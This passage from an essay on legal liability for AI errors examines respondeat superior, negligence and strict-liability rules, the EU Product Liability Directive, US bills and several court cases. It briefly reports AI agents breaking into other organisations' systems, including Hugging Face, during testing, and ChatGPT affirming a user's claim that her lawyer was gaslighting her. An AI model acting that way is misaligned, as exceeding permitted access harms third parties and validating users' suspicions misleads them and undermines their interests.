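Diamantis thinks the present law rewards companies for automating. A company pays for harm caused by software that replaces an employee only if the company itself was careless, but it pays for harm caused by a careless employee even if the company was careful. Suppose a firm's staff do 1,000 tasks a day and its errors cost $20,000 each, as before. Victims can prove an employee's negligence in four cases out of five, but can prove the firm's own negligence over its software in only one out of five.

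| | Employees | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per day | 5 | 15 |
| Victims' losses | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Share of errors for which the firm pays | 80% | 20% |
| Firm's liability | $80,000 | $60,000 |

The software does three times the damage, but the firm pays less in compensation. The direction of this effect follows from the legal rule, but the shares are invented, and real ones could differ less, particularly if the software keeps better records than people do.

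In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis writes that some corporations have discovered the loophole and are automating quickly to limit their liability. Saving on wages seems a likelier main motive, since an employer that saves a salary hardly needs a legal advantage too. The loophole could still tip a close decision, and it gives a firm that has already automated less reason to pay for better software.

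Diamantis proposes treating some algorithms as employees when deciding liability. Under his definition, a corporation employs an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, as if a human employee had caused it. He does not want to make the algorithm itself a legal person. In the 2021 article, he argued that judges could make a similar change without waiting for legislators, since judges created the employer's liability.

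The test works well for Air Canada's chatbot because the chatbot saved the airline staff time and the airline could correct it or switch it off. The result is less clear for a hospital that rents its infusion software. The hospital benefits from the software and can stop using it, but only the developer can retrain it. Both might have enough control to count as employers, and a court would then have to divide the damages between them.

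Some critics accept the result but dislike comparing AI to an employee. Brady, in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, argues that an employee can depart from what the company intended, while an AI system carries out the company's own design. Brady would treat the AI as part of the firm itself, much as some courts combine what several employees knew and attribute all of it to the company. This approach suits a bank that builds a system for its own use better than a company that buys software designed by somebody else. A victim who only wants compensation would often get the same outcome under either approach.

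Diamantis later set a standard for all such proposals in *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023). A rule should produce good outcomes, be realistic to bring into force, and encourage good programming, such as software that people can explain. Most of the available models fail this standard. Its conditions are demanding and can conflict. For example, the rule that would compensate the most victims may be the hardest to get past legislators or judges.

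### An error no reasonable employee would make

Calling software an employee is not enough to make the employer vicariously liable, because the employee must also have done something wrong. Courts judge a pharmacist against a reasonable pharmacist, but it is not obvious whom they should compare with software.

Suppose the infusion software makes fewer errors overall than the hospital's pharmacists did, but one day it passes a bag with "23.4%" printed on it in large red type because a sticker covers one corner of the label. No competent pharmacist would have made that mistake, so a court that compares this one decision with a pharmacist's will find negligence, and the hospital will have to pay the family. The family gets nothing if the court compares error rates instead, because the software's is lower than a reasonable pharmacist's.

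The first approach compensates this family, but it can penalise safer software. AI tends to make different errors from people, so a court that looks only at the strange errors will keep finding negligence without counting the ordinary errors that the software avoided. The second approach gives the hospital a reason to choose the safer system, but leaves victims to bear the losses from the errors that remain.

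In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis proposes a test based on error rates. Software would be negligent if it caused injury more often than the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same activity. Suppose pharmacists pass 50 wrong bags in every 100,000, existing AI systems pass 10, and a new system passes 30.

| Who checks a million bags | Errors by pharmacists | Errors by AI | Combined rate per 100,000 | Is the new system negligent? |
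|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists 900,000, AI 100,000 | 450 | 10 | 46 | No |
| Pharmacists 100,000, AI 900,000 | 50 | 90 | 14 | Yes |

The standard rises as better systems spread, which is one of its attractions. Diamantis also claims that it would lead firms to release every algorithm that makes people safer overall, and no others. The example casts some doubt on that, because in the first row a system that passed 48 wrong bags would count as negligent even though it would do better than the pharmacists it replaced.

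Liability would also change abruptly at the threshold, because victims of a system slightly under the combined rate would be owed nothing, while all the victims of one slightly over it could be owed compensation. The family with the red label can lose under this test however absurd the error, so the test is better for choosing software than for compensating the people the software hurts. Making the hospital pay for every wrong bag would help the family and still favour safer software, but liability would no longer depend on someone doing wrong.

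### When most victims never claim

A firm that is legally liable for its errors may still pay for few of them. Moffatt kept the screenshot, corresponded with the airline for months and brought a case over a few hundred dollars. Many customers would have given up, and others would never have discovered that the chatbot was wrong.

The economists Polinsky and Shavell worked out how large damages should be when some wrongdoers escape, in *Punitive Damages* (1998). If a firm pays for a share *p* of the harm it causes, a successful claimant should receive the harm divided by *p*. In the example of the $100 check, a firm that pays for only one error in five expects to save just $60 by checking, so it skips the check. With damages of five times the $20,000 harm, or $100,000, the same 1.5-point cut in the error rate saves the firm

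0.015 × 0.2 × $100,000 = $300.

The firm's saving equals the full harm that the check prevents only if damages are multiplied by five. If damages were doubled instead, the check would save the firm $120, which is enough to make the firm carry it out. But the firm would still skip an equally effective check that cost $200.

The multiplier is hard to use, partly because no court knows *p*. Larger awards also attract more claims. If the share of errors that led to payment rose from a fifth to two-fifths while the multiplier stayed at five, the check would save the firm $600, twice the harm it prevents, and the firm would pay for checks that cost more than the harm they prevented. In medicine, where roughly one deserving patient in 60 sues and gets paid, the multiplier would have to be about 60. But the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation,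 and courts normally award them only for especially bad conduct. English judges award them even less often.

It may be easier to raise *p* directly. If a chatbot gave 5,000 customers the same wrong answer, its logs should identify them, and a regulator or a class action can make the firm repay them all. A firm could not easily find every customer a human agent misinformed by telephone. Automation might narrow an accountability gap in this way, provided that someone outside the firm can obtain the logs.

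### Punishing managers as well as firms

In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (1993), Polinsky and Shavell explain why it might be useful for the state to punish careless employees even when their firm pays in full for the harm it causes. Such a firm has every reason to discipline them itself, but the worst it can usually do is dismiss them, and for some decisions the loss of a job is too small a threat. The state can add a fine or a prison sentence.

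Automation makes this argument more relevant because one manager's decision can affect every task the software does. Suppose a manager will lose a $20,000 bonus if testing delays a launch. Skipping the tests adds one percentage point to the chance of a flaw that costs $20 million, so it costs the firm $200,000 on average. The manager values the job at $500,000 and expects certain dismissal if the flaw appears. The threat of dismissal is then worth only

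0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000,

and the manager launches without the tests. The penalty would have to be as bad as losing $2 million before it outweighed the bonus. Few managers could pay a fine of that size, which is why Polinsky and Shavell's argument extends to prison.

But the firm has gentler options, such as paying the bonus only after the tests or refusing to launch without seeing the results. A personal penalty from the state makes most sense when the firm's leaders also want to skip the tests, or when the firm would go bankrupt before paying the damages.

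The state may also choose the wrong employee. In 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. As Diamantis recounts, Uber settled quickly with her family and prosecutors did not charge the company. They charged Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to monitor the computer from behind the wheel. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez seems to have been looking down before the crash, but inattention is a predictable result of watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, and the people who designed the job went unpunished.

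### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long it can take for accountability to reach the people who made the decisions. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it replaced much of the checking that government staff had done before accusing welfare recipients of being overpaid. From 2015, the government divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise. It wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

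| Date | Who answered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | The government | It conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful |
| May 2020 | The government | It announced refunds of A$721 million |
| June 2021 | The government | A judge approved a settlement that added A$112 million in compensation |
| July 2023 | Ministers and officials | A royal commission criticised them and referred some for possible action |
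| September 2024 | 12 current and former officials | An inquiry found that they had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times |
| September 2025 | The government | It agreed to pay victims another A$475 million |

The government paid because the debts it claimed had no legal basis, so victims did not have to show that a particular official had been careless. The government conceded this after about four years, and the conduct inquiry reported on the officials after about nine. By then several had left, including two former heads of department, and the public service could penalise only those who still worked there. The reported penalties included fines and demotions. In February 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred, after earlier declining to.

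When a private firm pays damages, its owners lose money, so they have a reason to find out which manager was responsible. Taxpayers funded the Robodebt settlements, and no senior official's pay depended on them. Personal sanctions therefore matter more in government than in business, but they are unlikely to deter much if they come after people have retired or changed jobs.

### When firms decide to keep people

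Some firms discover that they have replaced staff too soon. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff stay.

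The employees and their union had standing to make the bank explain itself, and they had seen the queues. But the dispute was about whether the jobs were still needed, and a customer who got a wrong answer from the bot could not have used the same procedure.

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model the decision as a comparison of costs that include risk. In simplified form, a firm replaces a person when

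*C*<sub>AI</sub> + *R*<sub>AI</sub> < *C*<sub>H</sub> + *R*<sub>H</sub>,

where *C* is the cost of getting the work done and *R* is the cost of the risks that come with it, such as unreliable work, broken rules and damage to the firm's reputation. The AI's cost includes its share of the expense of training the system, which shrinks as more tasks use the same system. Banerjee and Singh assume that this cost rises no faster with skill than human pay does. Pay rises steeply towards the top of a firm, so without the risk terms senior people would be especially tempting to replace.

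Risk can reverse this, because a mistake by a finance director usually does more damage than one by a clerk. In the following example, the annual figures are invented and all the AI's risk cost comes from liability for its errors.

| Post | Human: pay + risk | AI: cost + risk | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $50,000 + $5,000 | $10,000 + $20,000 | AI |
| Director, if the firm pays for all the AI's errors | $250,000 + $50,000 | $20,000 + $400,000 | Human |
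| Director, if the firm pays for one AI error in five | $250,000 + $50,000 | $20,000 + $80,000 | AI |

The firm keeps the director only if it expects to pay for most of the AI's errors. A gap in liability can therefore change who does the work as well as who bears the loss. Banerjee and Singh present their model as a guide to minimising a firm's costs under their assumptions, not as a forecast, and it omits how the law might respond to automation. They also identify conditions in which middle managers are especially exposed, which matters here because they often supervise the systems that have replaced more junior staff.

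## Making the developer liable

A hospital that rents software to check its infusions can switch the software off, but only the developer can correct it for every customer at once. Many lawyers and legislators therefore want the developer to pay when the software harms someone, whether or not the hospital also pays. They disagree about what a victim should have to prove and which losses the developer should cover.

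### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, made the best-known economic case for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that this person will prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than paying for it.

Suppose a flaw in how the software reads labels causes one error a year at each of 500 hospitals, and each error costs $20,000. The developer could fix the flaw for $1 million, or each hospital could pay a pharmacist $15,000 a year to recheck the affected bags.

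| Who pays for the errors | What they do | Total cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| The hospitals | Each pays for rechecking | $7.5 million a year |
| The developer | It corrects the flaw | $1 million once |

Patients are equally safe either way, but the hospitals' solution costs far more. The hospitals could each pay the developer $2,000 for the correction, but each would rather let the others pay, and they may not know that they share a problem.

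The developer is not always the one who can prevent an error most cheaply. A hospital that shelves concentrated saline next to the ordinary kind can move it for almost nothing, and the developer may never find out where it was kept. If the developer alone paid for the harm when a patient got the wrong bag, the hospital would have less reason to separate the two. Calabresi's argument therefore supports letting victims sue the developer while keeping the hospital liable too.

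It also gives some support to strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault. In a negligence case, a court has to decide whether the developer should have spent the $1 million, mostly from evidence in the developer's own files. Under strict liability, the developer decides whether the spending is worthwhile and pays for the errors that remain. The drawback is that the developer also pays for errors nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost.

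The main rules in force or under discussion make very different demands on the victim.

| Rule | What the victim must prove | Does purely financial loss count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | A defect, damage of a listed kind and a link between them | No |
| A professional standard for developers | The developer did less than competent developers customarily do | Probably, as in claims against lawyers |
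| Negligence for AI that is safer than people | The AI did something a reasonable person would not have done | Seldom |
| The developer as the employer's agent | The software's screening broke discrimination law | Yes, including lost pay |
| Immunity when a professional uses the AI | The developer was reckless or broke a condition of the immunity | Only if the victim first gets past the immunity |

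### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU comes closest to strict liability with its revised Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. A victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product even if customers only access it over the internet, and the company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

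If the infusion software ran in a European hospital, the dead child's family would start in a fairly strong position. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, the court must consider its failure to do so. The developer could not avoid liability by listing the software's weaknesses in a manual. It also could not avoid liability by arguing that the mistake arose from the software's own learning, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. Matthias thought that nobody had enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for its errors. EU legislators avoided that problem by making the developer liable for releasing such a machine.

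One wrong bag does not prove that the software is defective. The public may not be entitled to expect software that never errs, and a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. Judges will have to decide how many wrong bags amount to a defect.

The family would also get help with evidence. Once they have shown that their claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant material, and even to compile it in a form that they can understand. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It presumes that the software was defective in any of three situations:

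- The developer does not disclose the evidence it should.
- The software breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a rule that it must keep logs.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use.

Passing a bag with "23.4%" printed on it in large red type looks like an obvious malfunction, but the directive has another presumption for less obvious errors, such as a dose slightly too high for one patient's kidneys. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. The preamble gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity, and the family would not have to explain why the system is hard to understand. This helps most in countries where, unlike in the United States, courts normally demand a high degree of probability.

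The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It also has a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for AI. Its reach depends on how broadly the court describes what went wrong, as with foreseeability in a negligence case. Countries may remove the defence. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of the national laws by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to do without it while Germany keeps it.

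A developer remains liable for later defects as long as it can update the software. Another person's carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes the victim, so it could not pay the family less because a pharmacist had also missed the bag. A hospital that substantially modifies the software and puts it to use also becomes a manufacturer, so retraining a model on its own records could make a hospital liable as one.

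### Losses the directive leaves out

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Lost income counts if it results from an injury. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not count on their own.

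| Error | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Infusion software passes a wrong bag and a child dies | Yes, if the software was defective |
| A tax program miscalculates and the user pays a €30,000 penalty | No |
| A chatbot misstates an airline's refund rule | No |
| Screening software rejects older job applicants | No |
| An AI agent deletes a family's only copy of its photographs | Yes, at least for the cost of recovering them |
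| An AI agent deletes a company's customer records | No |

The directive therefore helps people injured when AI does the work of a pharmacist or driver, but does almost nothing for those who lose money when AI does the work of a lawyer, accountant or call-centre agent. They can still sue in contract or negligence, but those claims involve problems of proof.

It is also unclear how far the directive covers advice from a chatbot. According to its preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader who had followed a newspaper's health tip to leave grated horseradish on a foot for hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. The court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue the same about a chatbot that gives a parent the wrong dose for a child. The parent could reply that a newspaper carries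 a columnist's words, whereas an AI system produces its own, so a wrong dose shows that the system is unsafe. The parent seems to have the better argument, but the directive has only just begun to apply, so no court will have ruled on the question.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but only to the extent that the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output.

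### Late laws and a withdrawn directive

EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, and most were behind. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress, including Spain and Greece. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post from an Austrian software maker, reports that the German parliament passed its law on 8 October and that Austria had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. With Germany, at least four of the 27 countries had finished, and others may have done so during the autumn.

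A victim in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay. The delay will affect few people at first, because the new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Software already in use stays under the old rules unless an update is large enough to count as a new product.

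The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some of the people whom the first directive leaves out. It would have covered claims based on fault, including claims for financial loss where national law allows them. Victims would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but courts could then have presumed that the fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

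Some members of the European Parliament want to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens called the withdrawal a mistake. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The act lets regulators fine developers, but those fines do not compensate victims.

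Recent incidents have given the campaign some new support. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Uuk said several members see gaps in the law after AI agents got into other organisations' systems during testing. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The product directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because companies cannot claim under it. A claim by a person whose data the agents had destroyed might also have failed, because a manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service.

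### A professional standard for developers

A different approach is to treat the people who build AI as the law treats doctors. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, explains that American courts let a profession's customs set the standard of care when three conditions hold:

- The work requires judgement because the science is uncertain.
- Some bad outcomes are unavoidable even when practitioners do good work.
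- Society needs the service anyway.

Without this deference, jurors would too easily blame a competent surgeon for a death that good surgery could not have prevented.

Choi finds that AI developers largely meet the first two conditions. They choose a model's structure and training settings partly by trial and error, and even competent work produces models that cause harm. However, errors in a model are easier to measure than errors in ordinary software, so experts may eventually agree on firm standards. The third condition was not met in 2024, when AI was only beginning to be widely used.

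Choi therefore prefers strict liability for now, and compares AI with early aviation. In 1938 an influential summary of American injury law classed flying as ultrahazardous. Aeroplanes were hard to control, could do serious damage on the ground and were not yet a common or essential way to travel. Airlines later became essential, and Choi expects AI to do the same. Courts would then replace strict liability with the professional standard for matters of judgement, or with ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on what developers should do.

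The choice of standard could easily decide a case. Under the professional standard, the jury is not allowed to ask whether developers' customary practice is good enough. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, gives the example of OpenAI, which in March 2023 published a list of risks it had identified and tried to reduce. Under the ordinary standard, a jury could treat that list as evidence that the harm was foreseeable and then find the precautions inadequate, whereas under the professional standard OpenAI could credibly answer that it did more than most of its competitors.

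The professional standard has some advantages for victims. It would give legal force to the ethical principles that developers publish, provided those principles became customary. Choi also notes that professionals cannot escape malpractice claims by having clients sign a waiver, and software companies rely heavily on such terms.

Even so, custom is a weak standard for an industry this small. Hundreds of thousands of doctors create medical custom, while a handful of competing companies build the most capable AI models. If all of them skip the same test to release a model sooner, skipping it becomes customary.

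Choi's third condition has also become harder to deny since 2024, now that hospitals, law firms and call centres use AI every day. On his test, the case for strict liability weakens as people come to depend on AI, which is also when its errors will hurt more of them. Crootof shares his preference for strict liability in the near term but worries that "essential" and the other key terms are vague, and that one early ruling could bind later judges. She adds that courts need not use one standard for everything. They already judge a pharmacist who misfills a prescription by ordinary reasonable care. They could apply that standard to software that misreads a label and still defer to the developer on a difficult choice of training data.

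### Negligence for AI that is safer than people

Strict liability could discourage companies from replacing people with safer AI, because companies usually pay for a person's error only if that person was negligent. To address this, the legal scholar Ryan Abbott proposed in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that courts hold a supplier liable only for negligence if it proves that its AI is safer than a reasonable person at a task that people used to do. Courts would ask whether a reasonable person would have avoided the AI's act, and would not examine the AI's design.

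Suppose pharmacists pass 50 wrong bags in every 100,000 and software passes 30. A court would find 20 of the pharmacists' errors negligent, but a reasonable pharmacist would have avoided only six of the software's errors. Suppose also that each error costs $20,000, every eligible victim claims, and the developer adds its liability costs to the price of the software.

| Per 100,000 bags | Pharmacists | Software under strict liability | Software under Abbott's rule |
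|---|---|---|---|
| Patients injured | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Injured patients who get nothing | 30 | 0 | 24 |
| Cost of checking | $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of compensation | $400,000 | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| Total cost to the hospital | $600,000 | $650,000 | $170,000 |

Under strict liability the hospital keeps its pharmacists, because the software would cost it $50,000 more. Under Abbott's rule it switches to the software, and 20 fewer patients are injured. Even the number of injured patients who get no compensation falls, from 30 to 24.

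Diamantis would use error rates to settle every claim, whereas Abbott uses them only to decide which rule applies, and a court then looks at the particular act. The family in the red-label example would therefore win under Abbott's approach, though they could lose under Diamantis's test.

But the example works only because the law holds software to a stricter standard than people. If the hospital also had to pay for every error its pharmacists made, the pharmacists would cost it $1.2 million. It would then choose the software even under strict liability, and all 30 injured patients would be compensated.

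Abbott's rule also gives the developer little reason to improve software that has already passed the test. Suppose the developer could spend $100,000 to eliminate ten of the 24 errors that a reasonable pharmacist might also have made, preventing $200,000 of harm. It would do so under strict liability, because it would save $200,000 in damages, but not under Abbott's rule, because it already pays nothing for those errors.

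As a partial answer, Abbott proposes that once it is practical to use a computer for a task, courts should judge people by what a reasonable computer would have done. A hospital that kept using pharmacists instead of software would then be liable for errors that ordinary software would have caught. Courts could hold a developer to the same standard if its software fell behind its rivals'. Until the standard rises, though, many people harmed by the safer system would go uncompensated. Judges would also need trustworthy error rates, which are hard to get because the figures now come largely from the developers.

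### The developer as the employer's agent

Job applicants have made some progress against a developer by arguing that its software does an employer's work. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large companies use to handle applications. He was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

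Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. But American discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could qualify as an agent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Lin saw no reason to treat an agent differently because it did that job with software. She dismissed a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

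In May 2025 she let the age claims go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

The agency argument suits this situation. A biased recruiter affects one employer's applicants, most of whom never learn why they were rejected. The same bias in Workday's software could affect applicants to thousands of employers, and one lawsuit can make the developer explain how its tools work. Under some of these laws, applicants also don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, because a rule that screens out a protected group without a good enough reason can itself be unlawful.

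The argument is much weaker outside discrimination law. Discrimination statutes name agents, whereas in an ordinary injury case an agent is liable only for its own wrongs. Even if a court called the infusion software's developer the hospital's agent, the family would still have to prove that the developer had been careless or had sold a defective product.

### Immunity when a professional signs

Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed moving liability in the opposite direction. Her bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, known as the RISE Act, would protect a developer from lawsuits when a licensed professional uses its AI to serve a client and the AI makes an error. In exchange, the developer would have to publish:

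- a model card that describes the AI's training data, test results and limitations;
- the model's specification, including instructions that users normally cannot see;
- clear documentation for professionals of the AI's known weaknesses and proper uses.

The developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to update its disclosures within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new weakness. The immunity would override state law but would not cover recklessness, deliberate wrongdoing or fraud.

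*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) argues that professionals should verify AI output and stand behind their advice, and that different rules in each state discourage investment, though it gives no figures for this. There is a reasonable case for part of this, since a doctor, unlike the developer, knows the patient, and a victim would have an obvious person to sue. The disclosure would also be valuable, because a hospital choosing between two products often cannot find out how either fails.

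The main objection is that a doctor who reads the specification still cannot tell which answer is wrong, because it describes how the software should behave, not whether it has misread the label on this bag. The bill's own findings state that limited transparency makes it hard for professionals to judge when to use AI. Better documentation would help them decide, but it would help less with reviewing one result after another, when they would still be prone to automation bias.

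The bill would also excuse ordinary carelessness by developers, because its definition of an error includes false outputs that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. A patient already has no claim against a doctor who reasonably relied on an approved tool, and under the bill the developer would be immune too. The patient would get nothing unless the hospital had been careless, so the bill would create an accountability gap.

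The immunity applies only if a professional uses the tool. A developer would therefore have a reason to sell infusion software that requires a pharmacist's sign-off, even if the pharmacist had no time to check the bags.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make developers easier to sue. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue over unsafe design or inadequate warnings. As introduced, the bill counted financial injury as harm, which the EU directive does not. It would also stop developers from using contracts to take away users' rights.

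A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026. The RISE and AI LEAD bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

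### What supplier contracts do

Even without new laws, developers and their customers can divide the cost of errors by contract. Software companies commonly cap what they owe a business customer at about a year's fees. OpenAI's consumer terms have limited its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.

Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for its infusion software, and a wrong bag leads to a $7 million settlement like the one in Cleveland. If the contract caps the developer's share at a year's fees, the developer pays less than 3% and the hospital or its insurer pays the rest. A court may have held the hospital liable assuming it could recover the cost from whoever caused the flaw, but the contract prevents it from recovering most of that cost. With such a cap, the developer in the earlier example would have little financial reason to spend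 $1 million on a correction that saves its customers $10 million a year, unless they threatened to leave.

Customers with enough bargaining power can get better terms. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over AI output, because companies were reluctant to use the products without that protection. Standard contracts rarely include a similar promise about wrong answers, which are much more common than copyright claims and harder to price.

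The cap does not bind the family, who never signed the contract, so they can still sue the developer if the law gives them a claim. In Europe it will not bind the hospital's patients or the developer's own consumers, because the directive bars contracts from limiting what an injured person is owed. Companies can still shift the loss among themselves afterwards. For instance, a manufacturer that uses a small software firm's program as a component can agree not to reclaim compensation from the firm. Reed Smith advises businesses to review their supplier contracts before the new rules apply, particularly the terms on reclaiming compensation and on who provides safety updates.

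### Whether liability slows useful AI

The usual objection to developer liability is that it will delay products that save lives. A developer that pays for every injury but receives only part of the benefit in its price may keep a useful product off the market. Businesses have similarly complained about the EU's presumptions. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, executives and lawyers at a roundtable in March 2026 warned that inconsistent national laws could increase the risk of lawsuits. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, wants official guidance on what the presumptions mean.

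Crootof replies that if the developer is excused, victims whom nobody else compensates bear the loss themselves and in effect subsidise the product.

Research on other technologies suggests that the effect depends on who faces the liability. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that US state limits on doctors' and hospitals' malpractice liability were associated with fewer medical device patents. A likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment, which gives inventors more reason to develop it. By the same logic, a hospital that is liable for wrong infusion bags has more reason to buy reliable infusion software.

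In a later study, Galasso and Luo found the opposite effect. Around 1990, after some medical implants failed, patients sued the suppliers of the plastics used in them. DuPont had sold a few cents' worth of material for each jaw implant at issue, and it spent millions defending itself. Large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, and inventors then produced far fewer new implants.

A company that sells access to a general-purpose AI model could react in the same way. If a small firm pays it a few hundred dollars a month to run a dosing tool, one lawsuit could cost more than the account will ever earn, so the company may ban medical uses. In 1998 Congress dealt with the implant problem by protecting suppliers whose raw materials met the agreed specifications, but it left patients free to sue the implant's maker. Under the RISE Act, patients could lose their claim against the maker as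 well.

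## Licences when the practitioner is software

A developer that fears lawsuits still decides for itself when its software is ready to use. Doctors and lawyers cannot decide this for themselves, because a state checks their training, usually makes them pass an examination, and only then lets them take patients or clients.

The early laws on midwives suggest that checking people before they start work can save lives even if the state never punishes anyone. A licence also limits what its holder may do. For example, a pharmacy technician may mix an infusion, but a pharmacist has to approve it. A board can later withdraw the licence. A general-purpose chatbot that gives medical advice has passed no such check, and no licensing board oversees it.

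Lawmakers and regulators have responded in three ways. Some reserve licensed work for people, some suspend the licensing rules for selected companies, and a few want to license the software itself.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The first big test of the rules against unlicensed practice began in Chicago on 4 March 2026, when the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024 and signed away her right to reopen it. According to the complaint, when she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, he reminded her of this. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed him and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, counts 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena. When the motion to reopen failed, she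 used ChatGPT to bring a new lawsuit.

Nippon wants $10.3 million. It alleges that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, helped Dela Torre abuse the court process and practised law in Illinois without a licence.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill" (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). It also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do it. The case was still pending in October (Kalish, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, 2026).

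OpenAI's position has some precedent. Anyone may publish information about the law. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, go on selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and advice, because he did not advise individual readers. But in 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and helped them fill in legal forms. Within months the Texas legislature allowed such programs if they carried a clear statement that they were no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeal court threw out the ban.

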